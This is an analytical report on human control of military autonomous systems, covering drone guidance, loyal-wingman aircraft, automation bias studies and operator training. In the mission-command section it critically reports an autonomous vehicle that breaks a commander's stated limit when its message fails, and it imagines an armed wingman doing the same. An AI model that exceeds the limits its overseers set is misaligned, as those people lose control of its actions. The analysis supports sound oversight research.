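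Better guidance can also give the pilot's choice of target more effect, because the drone is more likely to hit that target. Suppose pilots choose the right target 95 per cent of the time and need 15 hits. With a hit rate of 15 per cent, they launch 100 drones and 85 miss. If guidance raises the rate to 75 per cent, they launch 20 and five miss, which is much safer for people living nearby. About one of the 15 hits is on a wrong target in either case. But if the army launches all 100 drones with guidance, it gets 75 hits, and about four are on wrong targets.

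Kramer writes that some experts want all weapons to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. This is a strong argument for letting software lock onto a target that a person has chosen. It supports drones that choose their own targets only if the software chooses at least as well as a pilot would, and the few known strikes are far too little evidence of that.

Ukraine hopes that guidance will eventually let one person run many drones. Pilots would probably choose targets better if they used the time saved on steering to study each target for longer. Running more drones would probably make their choices worse, however accurately each drone flies.

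## Uncrewed wingmen and the case for treating machines as partners

A level of automation poorly describes the job of a pilot who runs several drones at once. It can specify who approves each shot, but it leaves out how the pilot keeps track of the drones, what the pilot can rely on them to do, and how to change a plan partway through. Some engineers therefore want to drop levels and start from how people and machines work together.

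### The advice to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. A board task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and concluded that the levels did designers more harm than good.

The task force objected that a vehicle is rarely at a single level. An uncrewed aircraft may hold its course unaided while one person points its camera and another decides whether to fire, and a minute later the aircraft and the two people may divide the work differently. The task force also disliked how the armed services had turned levels into development plans, with each higher level as a milestone. Engineers who follow such a plan keep adding functions to the machine and neglect the displays an operator needs to confirm that it is still doing what the mission needs. When conditions change,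 the services have to fill the gaps with extra staff.

The task force accepted that Sheridan's levels gave people a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment. It criticised later versions, not Sheridan's original, for presenting the levels as stages to progress through.

Under its alternative, designers list everyone involved, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and assign each mental task to a person, the computer or both. They repeat this for each phase of the mission, since an aircraft that can take off by itself may still need help when a new target appears. They also check what the automation costs elsewhere, using five trade-offs:

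| Trade-off | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Performing best in expected conditions, or coping with surprises | The system becomes brittle |
| Following a plan efficiently, or checking that it still applies | Everyone stays locked into the wrong plan |
| Concentrating action in one unit, or spreading it across several | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Local detail, or the wider picture | Too much data slows decisions |
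| Short-term goals, or long-term ones | Cooperation breaks down |

The task force illustrated the first trade-off with drone patrols. Planners had expected to fly 20 reconnaissance patrols, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. Although the aircraft were unmanned, a single patrol often needed 170 people to support it. At that rate, 85 patrols would need 14,450 people.

The framework is a good checklist, but designers cannot use it to calculate an answer. The task force wanted a formal measure of brittleness but did not have one. It also assured commanders that humans supervise all autonomous systems to some degree. That reasonably described American systems in 2012, but it poorly describes the Russian drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia without antennas, because their operators could not supervise them after launch.

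### Designing for interdependence

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) described coactive design, their approach to making machines function less like tools and more like teammates. Designers who use it look for points where the operator's work depends on what the machine is doing, or vice versa, and build the machine to support that interdependence.

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, writing with the same group, set three requirements. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does, for example with an order, warning or suggestion.

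Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich use the example of a walking robot crossing rubble. Its software can plan where to put each foot and wait for the operator to approve the plan, which is level 5 on the 1978 scale. The operator might see only a message that a plan is ready, or might see every planned step drawn on a picture of the ground. An operator who notices that the fourth step lands on a loose brick might be able to move that step, or might have to reject the whole plan and hope for a better one. All of these designs are level 5, but only some would let the operator prevent a fall.

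To find such differences, designers break a task into small parts and list the abilities each part requires. For each ability, they record whether the person or the machine can do it reliably, do it with occasional failures, only contribute, or not do it at all, and whether the other party could help. If the robot usually judges footholds correctly but sometimes misjudges loose ground, and a person can spot loose ground on camera, the robot should show its planned steps before it moves. Designers who simply divided the labour would give the whole job to the robot because it is usually right.

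The three requirements also help explain the earlier cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could see the computer's label but little of the basis for it, so observability was poor. The tactical director in the F/A-18 incident did not expect that bringing launchers to ready would fire one, a failure of predictability. A Ukrainian pilot whose radio link fails after target lock loses directability. The level of automation differed in each case, and knowing it would not have identified the problem.

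### What levels are still good for

Levels are a simple way to describe trade-offs. A commander can tell a crew in a few words that the gun now needs approval for every shot, and the crew can remember it under fire. A table of several dozen abilities would not work for that. Levels also let researchers compare different systems. Wickens and colleagues could combine 18 experiments only because they could rank systems from less to more automated. An interdependence table describes one task for one team, and it is hard to see how researchers could combine 18 of them.

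The two methods are compatible if they are used for different purposes. Designers can use levels to specify what happens to a single decision when nobody answers, and interdependence analysis to establish what the person needs to answer well. The task force's complaint about using levels as a development plan was justified, but its advice to abandon them altogether seems too strong.

There is little evidence that interdependence analysis produces better cockpits. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) used it to design a simulator in which a pilot flies a French Rafale fighter, strikes ground targets, refuels in the air, avoids missiles and works with a drone. Pilots had no help in one condition and an autopilot they could switch on in another. In the third, an AI recommended when it should take over the flying, and the pilot could accept or refuse.

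| Condition | Missed strikes | Overall performance | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 33.3% | 64% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot | 12.5% | 81% | 13.4 |
| AI recommendations | 8.3% | 89% | 12.6 |

The improvement looks large, but this was a pilot study. The percentages would fit 24 strikes in each condition, with eight misses without help, three with an ordinary autopilot and two with the AI. If so, the AI and the autopilot differed by one strike. The order of the flights also favoured the AI. Every participant flew without help, then with the autopilot, then with the AI, and repeated the sequence, so in each round they had the most practice by the time they reached the AI. The AI controlled height and heading but did not choose targets. Like Hancock's, the experiment gives some support to handing over the flying, but it does not show that the advanced form of teaming is better than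 an ordinary autopilot.

### What a pilot delegates to a wingman

Air forces are now building aircraft for this kind of teamwork. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) describes the "loyal wingman" concept, in which the pilot of a crewed fighter directs a handful of cheaper uncrewed aircraft that can fly ahead to scout, jam radars, attack, or draw fire. At least seven countries had such a programme in 2023, including China, Russia, Turkey and Australia.

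The American version is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. Its first two types are Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, which both began flight tests in the second half of 2025. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both in June 2026 and plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. Their first role is air-to-air combat, and FlightGlobal's *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype* (2026) reports that later versions should add ground attack and electronic warfare.

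An earlier demonstration, which General Atomics disclosed in November 2025, gives an idea of the pilot's job. The pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20 drone (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, the pilot commanded the drone to fly to set points, patrol an area and go through an engagement with an airborne threat. The drone's software controlled its flight to carry out each command, so the pilot didn't need a joystick to fly the drone.

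In October 2026, an F-22 pilot similarly directed one of the new aircraft, a single YFQ-44A. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot gave broad instructions, and the aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the play and leaves the other players to run it. Singsit's (2026) *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force has not disclosed the specific manoeuvres or tasks, or given details of the software.

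The table sets out who does what, and how far public tests had gone by early December 2026.

| Task | Human's part | Aircraft's part | Public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying and positioning | Gives a broad instruction | Chooses and flies the manoeuvre | One F-22 with one YFQ-44A |
| Fighting | Assigns the task | Works out how to perform it | Simulated tasks only |
| Releasing a weapon | Decides whether to release it | Runs the firing sequence | One announced missile shot by each type |
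| Working as a group in combat | Directs several aircraft | Coordinates with the others | No public results for CCAs |

### Who authorises the missile

The first shot came in July 2026, when a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile without a warhead over the Mojave Desert at a virtual target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator, who commands the aircraft at all times, decides whether to release any weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the tests showed that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

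The two statements are compatible if the person decides to fire and the aircraft then opens a bay, passes data to the missile and releases it. That is level 5 on the 1978 scale. But how much the person decides depends on the parameters. A pilot might authorise one missile at one aircraft they have just identified, or shots at any hostile aircraft in a certain area for the next ten minutes, in which case the wingman's software would determine which aircraft were hostile. A person would have made a decision in both cases, but would have looked at the target only in the first. The Air Force has not published the limits that pilots will be able to set.

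Jamming makes the distinction more important. If an operator has to confirm each shot, a wingman that loses its link cannot fire, which gives the enemy a good reason to jam it. The wingman can keep fighting if the pilot can give permission in advance, but then nobody can withdraw that permission until the link returns. Saying that an operator keeps command "at all times" leaves open what the aircraft does when the link fails.

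In November, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights had checked whether the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that both types were due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December. These shots are good evidence that the aircraft can release a missile on command, but they did not test whether a pilot in a busy cockpit can decide well on a wingman's behalf.

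Some rough arithmetic shows why that could be difficult. If each wingman needs a new instruction once a minute, and giving it takes eight seconds, including a look at the tablet, one wingman takes up 13 per cent of the pilot's time and four take up 53 per cent. In a fight, each might need an instruction every 20 seconds, and four wingmen would then need 96 seconds of attention per minute. The pilot, who would also be flying a fighter, would have to give broader instructions or ignore some of the aircraft. Tests with one wingman cannot show how many a pilot can handle.

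### Dogfights and battle plans

Trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, suggest that software can do the flying in a close fight. In its AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, a program by the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated rounds. The program was given its opponent's exact position, which no real radar can guarantee, and it took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid in training.

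DARPA then moved to real aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution programme. In September 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against an ordinary F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over. DARPA announced the flights in 2024 without revealing who won. One aim of the programme was to learn when pilots trust such software enough to leave the close fight to it while they manage the wider battle.

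These dogfights had a single, known opponent, so winning them shows that the software can manoeuvre and aim, but not that it could recognise a friendly Tornado with a broken transponder. This supports the CCA programme's division of work, in which the aircraft flies itself and a human decides whether to shoot.

The Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments tested human-machine teamwork in planning. An officer involved in the programme said that September that software had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. After the third experiment, the Air Force reported that assessors had judged 97 per cent of the plans from the best software to be workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans from people working without it, who typically needed about 19 minutes.

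Only the best product reached 97 per cent. Even at that rate, the software could give an officer more bad plans than people would. If a human team writes three plans, one or two will be unworkable, compared with about three of the 90 that software might write in the same time. An officer choosing at random is much less likely to pick a bad plan from the 90, but has to find all three bad ones to be certain of avoiding them. A workable plan can also be a poor choice for reasons that the software does not account for.

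Calling the officers and the software a team does not remove the danger, seen in Rovira's study, that people will follow a bad recommendation.

### Commanding a machine

Armies already use mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, to direct subordinates whom nobody can watch all the time. A commander states the purpose of a task, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command to machines.

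Proponents of "meaningful human command" offer it as a replacement for "meaningful human control", a policy term that they take to mean a person overseeing a system directly and able to intervene. They argue that constant oversight needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. Under meaningful human command, the person would set the limits and the machine would act within them.

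They then consider whether a machine can satisfy the principles of mission command. An earlier assessment by Robert Bunker, published by the Association of the United States Army in 2020, was doubtful about most of them. Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic:

| Principle | What it involves | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Can a machine meet it? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
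| Shared understanding | Both see the problem and its risks in the same way | In some contexts | Yes, if the commander can be confident in how the machine functions |
| Commander's intent | The subordinate works towards a stated purpose and end state | In some contexts | Yes |
| Mission orders | Orders give the result to achieve and leave the method open | In some contexts | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate acts independently but within the intent | In some contexts | Yes, inside limits set beforehand |
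| Risk acceptance | The subordinate manages an agreed risk and acts decisively | Yes | Yes |

A commander can have confidence in a machine, but trust between them cannot be mutual because the machine cannot trust the commander. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way confidence may be enough if the machine is reliable and people continue to oversee it.

The revised ratings are based largely on a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach the unit, and the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one with moderate risk. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed and to send a notification and a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's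 message to the commander does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the decision afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the unapproved detour as a good example of disciplined initiative. On a one-hour journey, though, the vehicle would have exceeded its limit by little more than a minute, and waiting could have killed the soldier. Most people would want it to continue. The order also left out what to do if the commander could not answer, and the vehicle went ahead. Levels 5 and 6 differ on the same point.

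For a weapon, the same behaviour could be disastrous. An armed wingman might have orders to ask before attacking anything outside a certain area. If it lost contact, saw a target just over the boundary and attacked because it inferred that the commander wanted the enemy stopped, it would be following the intent but breaking the limit. A human subordinate can recognise that some limits are firmer than others, and can face a court martial for getting it wrong. A machine would need its designers to mark in advance which limits it may never relax. Hepworth and colleagues call for certified bounds on behaviour, but they let the vehicle in their story relax one, and they want their approach to cover all military AI.

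Another difficulty, which Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers have measured "shared understanding" only from the human side, usually with questionnaires, and have not defined or measured what the machine understands. It is hard to be confident in a "yes" for something nobody can measure. Their revised ratings are better read as a list of what engineers would have to build and test. They say that putting the story into practice would require translating the commander's intent into a form the machine can act on.

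The approach suits some situations well. The depot gun's operator already commands in this sense when marking out no-fire zones and entering the flight times of friendly drones, and those instructions work even when the operator has no time to examine each target.

### How well "partner" fits

A partner, as defined earlier, begins actions that nobody has just ordered, and its operator has to coordinate with it. By that definition, the CCA in its public trials was still mostly a tool, because it waited for instructions, although it had a lot of freedom in how to carry them out. The vehicle in the fictional evacuation was closer to a partner, because it proposed routes and changed the plan by itself.

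Teamwork requires more than initiative, however. A Patriot battery in automatic mode starts engagements without an order, but as a teammate it performed terribly in 2003. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) cites an earlier framework that requires transparency, two-way communication and authority that stays with the operator. The CCA clearly meets the last requirement, at least on paper. Its pilot can send it instructions, but the Air Force has published little about what information the aircraft gives the pilot or how it would explain a choice. Communication with Maven is two-way to some extent, since analysts correct its labels, but Centcom staff wrongly expected it to warn them about old intelligence, as a competent human colleague might have done by telling them that nobody had checked it.

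Military writers often use "teaming" far more loosely. The Atlantic Council applies it to any use of AI alongside people, including software with no body, and describes the machine as having "a degree of agency". That covers everything from a program that sorts images to a swarm of drones. This broad usage may help persuade officials that software needs as much attention as robots, but it does not show whether a particular machine adjusts to its user.

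The case for calling an uncrewed wingman a partner is that the word directs attention to the right problems. Designers who think of it this way are more likely to consider what it should report, when it should interrupt and how a pilot can correct it. Pilots may also prepare better if they expect to coordinate with a machine that acts on its own between instructions. The word does not have to imply equality. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than the other way round.

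The main objection to treating machines as partners is that it blurs responsibility. People readily treat machines as if they had motives. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its software. The soldiers conclude that it likes the sergeant and begin to treat it like a dog. This is harmless with a supply vehicle, but a pilot who thinks of an armed aircraft as a loyal colleague may check its decisions less. It also becomes easier to blame the wingman for a bad shot instead of a person.

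Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make the chain of decisions that leads to a machine's use, so responsibility never disappears. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable through its existing rules and chain of command. They are right that the chain of decisions exists, but when a whole unit is responsible, it can be hard to hold anyone in it to account. The wrong person can also be blamed, as Hawley thought happened when an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director after the F/A-18 shootdown. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), a briefing on the Defense Science Board study, warned that autonomous systems can open gaps between responsibility and authority. A pilot faces such a gap when he or she must answer for four wingmen but has time to direct only two.

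Hepworth and colleagues also want robots to have the equivalent of a rank, to show what they are fit to do and where they stand in the flow of information. They say this is not meant to make robots seem human. But soldiers associate rank with people who give orders and take the blame for them, so a certificate listing the robot's approved tasks would be safer.

The term "partner" is useful in design and training, where the subject is how a pilot and an aircraft coordinate, but it should not be used in an order to fire or an accident report. If an uncrewed wingman shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators will need to know who authorised the shot, what limits that person set, and what the wingman had shown them at the time.

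## What operators must know, and how it is designed for

If a scale requires a pilot to approve every shot by four wingmen, but the pilot has time to direct only two, nobody is approving the shots of the other two. This is a design fault, as van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They want humans to make all the moral decisions in such a team, but add that designers must not give anyone a decision without the time and information to make it. Their example is a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic, leaving the driver to take the blame for a crash without ever having really been in control.

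Designers settle much of this before a crew arrives. The depot gun's operator has 22 seconds for a single drone because of the radar's range, and training cannot lengthen that time. Nor can a crew add a camera picture or a veto button that the designers left out. If a force buys a weapon on the understanding that an operator will judge each shot, it should require evidence, before fielding the weapon, that ordinary operators can do so. Otherwise the weapon may be more automated in practice than the force intended. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes Hawley's view that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

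### The parts of technical ability

Technical ability is the knowledge and practised skill an operator needs to judge, correct, stop or replace the machine. An operator can be good at one part of it and bad at another, so each part needs its own test. For the depot gun, the parts might look like this:

| Ability | What the operator needs | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the system senses and where it fails | Knows that fog makes the gun mislabel friendly drones | Ask for a prediction before the label appears |
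| Reading its confidence | Knows how often a "90 per cent" label is wrong at this depot | Compare the operator's estimates with the gun's record |
| Noticing a wrong output | Sees that a "hostile" drone is following a friendly return route | Plant wrong labels among the right ones |
| Stopping it | Can veto one burst or shut down the whole gun without hunting for the control | Time both during a simulated raid |
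| Doing the task without it | Can identify drones on camera and aim by hand | Turn off the classifier without warning |

Stopping the gun is probably the easiest of these skills to teach, but it is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when to do it. To notice a wrong label, the operator usually needs evidence that the gun did not use, such as a flight schedule. With some weapons, the operator cannot take over by hand. Nobody can intercept a ballistic missile manually, so the designers of a missile defence system have to plan another fallback, such as a second battery.

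Confidence scores are harder to interpret than they look. Puscas discusses a screen that gives an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. This figure does not establish whether the probability is high enough to attack, and an operator may react differently if the same estimate is shown as "13 per cent uncertainty".

The figure's meaning can also change with the proportion of drones that are hostile. Suppose a classifier labels 87 per cent of hostile drones correctly and 87 per cent of friendly ones. In a trial with 500 of each, it labels 435 hostile drones and 65 friendly ones "hostile", so that label is right 87 per cent of the time. Near a friendly air base, there might be 100 hostile drones and 900 friendly ones. The same classifier would then label 87 hostile drones and 117 friendly ones "hostile", and the label would be right only 43 per cent of the time. An operator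 would be wrong to trust the label as much there as in the trial.

### A little knowledge of AI

Teaching operators a little about AI in general may make them rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback, and then judged ten more. They had ten or seven seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

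After most of these answers, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing, and randomised whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, they received no advice.

The table shows how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI, as estimated by a statistical model that held other factors constant.

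| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too readily, and those who know a lot have learned its limits.

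However, the experiment measured how often people changed their answers, and changing a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of advice. Many participants had reason to want help, because when practising they identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing. Among those who did badly in practice, changes made after AI advice were improvements about half the time for people with little AI background and nearly 70 per cent of the time for people with a lot. This supports the idea that knowledge helps, but the top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

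Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had identified none. The skilled group changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to people who had done badly.

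In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

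Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to reject.

The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were much better at identifying the practice aircraft, with 77 per cent right against 52 per cent, but neither AI background nor practice performance significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education may have helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart.

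Neither experiment included training, so neither can show which kind of course works. But they give instructors a good reason to test people after a course on how they respond to wrong advice, not only on what they remember.

### Displays, alarms and explanations

A good interface shows operators the information they need for a decision and spares them other work. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about where it pointed, so designers looked for controls that would free them from managing the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, which they didn't need to do for the mission.

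The US directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Puscas warns that designers may take this kind of requirement as a call for simplicity. Some engineers argue that a simple screen only hides a system's complexity from its users. If the depot gun's screen showed only the word "hostile", the label would be easy to read but almost impossible to check. A better screen would show the label beside the features that led to it, the camera picture and the flight schedule.

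Alarms can help with long quiet periods. Puscas mentions messages that prompt the operator to check the system's status, and a British defence ministry proposal to have operators search for particular objects or anomalies. But people learn to silence an alarm that sounds constantly, and one expert told Puscas that a sudden event after a long quiet spell is hard to make sense of "no matter how good the interface is". Endsley, whom Puscas also interviewed, thought operators needed meaningful tasks instead. The gun's operator could use a quiet hour to identify the "unknown" objects on the screen or update the no-fire zones, which would help in the next raid.

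Explanations take time to read. When four drones arrive together and the operator has 5.5 seconds for each, a four-second explanation leaves 1.5 seconds for the camera picture. Puscas distinguishes transparency, which shows what a system is doing, from explanations of what it did earlier. During a raid, the operator mainly needs transparency. A fuller explanation is more useful afterwards, when a crew can review the gun's mistakes and learn what to expect next time.

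Puscas notes that explanations can also mislead people, by persuading them to accept an output that needs more checking or by reinforcing a mistaken idea of how the system works. She cites research in which showing a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over. But in the experiment with uncrewed vehicles described earlier, showing the recommender's confidence did not help. Designers therefore need to test the particular display with the people who will use it.

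A system that appears to explain everything also makes it easy to blame the operator for every mistake, even one that nobody could have found in the time available.

### Controls to interrupt

An operator who has noticed a mistake needs to know exactly what will happen if they do nothing. The Dutch research organisation TNO tried to make this clear on a display for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the boats make routine manoeuvres automatically but require human approval for safety-critical actions. Before a mission, a crew could lock certain actions so that nobody can switch them to automatic during it. The screen would show which mode applies and a countdown for any veto.

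The countdown is a good idea, but the name of the stricter mode, "human-approved execution", is misleading because the system acts either after a human approves or when the countdown runs out. Acting when the countdown runs out is level 6 on the 1978 scale, although van Tuijn and colleagues describe the operator as in the loop. An operator who took the name literally might not respond when unsure about a target, expecting the boat to hold its fire. Van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion about modes as a disadvantage of their design.

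They also listed the design's requirements for the operator alongside those for the system. The operator must be able to interpret raw sensor data, judge ranked options under time pressure, understand which functions are automatic, and interpret the system's reasons without relying on them too much. This gives instructors a list of what to teach.

### Automation that changes with the workload

A fixed division of work can leave an operator bored during a quiet hour and overwhelmed during a raid. Adaptive automation is meant to solve this by shifting tasks between person and computer as conditions change. The National Academies distinguish it from adaptable automation, in which the operator decides when to shift tasks. An adaptive system can shift them at set times, after a critical event, when the operator's performance drops, or when the operator shows bodily signs of strain.

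Studies have found that mixing periods of manual and automatic control can reduce workload, keep operators more engaged and help them retain their skills. US Air Force fighters have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, though it may make pilots complacent. This is close to an ideal case for automatic takeover, because the pilot has no time to decide and would almost always want to avoid the ground.

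In the few studies that compare the two approaches, people have generally done better when they controlled the shifts themselves. They can prepare for a change they have chosen. But an operator in a raid may be too busy to choose one, so some researchers recommend combining the two approaches.

Every handover also takes time. Suppose the depot gun has been working automatically and returns the decision to its operator when a drone appears. If the operator needs 7 of the 22 seconds to find out what is going on, 15 are left. A proper check takes 8 seconds, so the operator can check only one drone instead of two, even though the handover was intended to give the human more control.

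If the gun instead fired without approval whenever more than two drones approached, no human would check the target when the sky was most crowded, which is also when a friendly drone is easiest to overlook. It would be safer for the computer to take over other work first, such as pointing the camera or filtering out birds, and leave the decision to fire with the operator for as long as possible.

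Operators can also prepare some changes in advance. The National Academies describe "playbooks", sets of preset behaviours ("plays") that an operator can call up with a single command. In experiments, playbooks reduced workload even when the plays did not quite fit the situation. A play for returning aircraft might stop the gun from firing into part of the sky and require approval to fire everywhere else. The operator would still have to remember which play was running. The National Academies want more research on whether people lose track of events when they give only broad commands.

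### Turning a role into a requirement

A manufacturer cannot test a system against a requirement that says only "human control". In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describe how a NATO group tried to define the term more usefully. The group identified six conditions for control. The human needs a real choice of actions, some means of changing what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour.

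The group then drafted sample requirements for each condition. One requires the system to give a trained person sufficient time to understand what is happening, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project must define "sufficient" with a measurable value. Boardman and McNeish expect acceptance tests for many of these requirements to involve users in live or simulated conditions.

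Completing the specification is the hard part, and it starts with the users. Puscas recommends that designers talk to operators, watch them work and have them try the interface, and that they repeat this as the design changes. For the depot gun, the designers would learn where operators look first, which sources they consult and how long a proper check takes. If a check takes 8 seconds, the specification can limit each operator to two drones. The designers then have to provide a second operator, a longer-range radar or an openly automatic mode for larger raids.

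The people in the trials should resemble the people who will use the weapon. Only four naval experts evaluated the TNO displays, two for the early versions and two for the later one. That is a reasonable way to find problems in a concept, but it cannot show that an ordinary crew could use the display at the end of a night shift. Trials also have to include confusing cases, which the Patriot crews' drills mostly lacked. Part of each trial should take place when the crew is tired, because people make more errors the longer they supervise.

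Failure drills can measure whether operators notice wrong outputs. Suppose the army wants to be 95 per cent confident that crews miss fewer than 5 per cent of the gun's wrong labels. If crews missed 5 per cent, their chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 59. They would therefore have to catch 59 planted errors without missing any, so one drill with one obvious error would prove very little. If one label in 20 is wrong, the test takes 1,180 labels, preferably spread over many crews. Instructors should not announce the drill, because people who expect mistakes are more likely to find them.

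Software updates can make these results obsolete. Boardman and McNeish call for a fresh assessment when developers retrain a model or a force uses the system in a new environment. An update may raise the gun's average accuracy but still mislead an experienced operator. If the old software made most of its mistakes in fog and the new version makes fewer, but mainly at dusk, the operator will check carefully at the wrong times. Systems that go on learning in the field pose an even harder problem because, as Puscas points out, they may learn things that were not part of their training.

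Retraining every user after every update would take a lot of time. Maven's developers produced a new version every 90 days during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. At that pace, a one-hour refresher for each of Maven's estimated 80,000 users would take 320,000 hours a year, the full-time work of nearly 180 people. It would take less time to repeat the planted-error test with a sample of users after each update, and recertify everyone only if the sample does worse or the system has started to fail in new ways.

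### What forces required in 2025 and 2026

The clearest new requirement of 2026 was much more basic. The US Marine Corps ordered every Marine to complete a 45-minute online AI course by 31 December, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). The course covers generative AI, including the chatbots on the Pentagon's platform, and a spokesperson said it promotes awareness rather than technical expertise. Intermediate and advanced courses were still in development in May.

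A course like this can teach people what a chatbot is and when they may use one. It probably adds more to familiarity than to knowledge, and familiarity had the highest peak in Horowitz and Kahn's results. That doesn't prove the course will make Marines rely too much on AI, but the Corps could easily test this by giving some of them wrong advice before and after the course.

Other programmes were for specialists. The US Army created a career track for AI officers, who will work on faster battlefield decisions, logistics and autonomous systems. The first selection round was due in January 2026 (The Decoder, *US Army creates dedicated AI officer career track*). In November, a senior official described AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training the Pentagon's cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). For the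 Air Force, the RAND Corporation proposed certificates that people could add to over time (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*).

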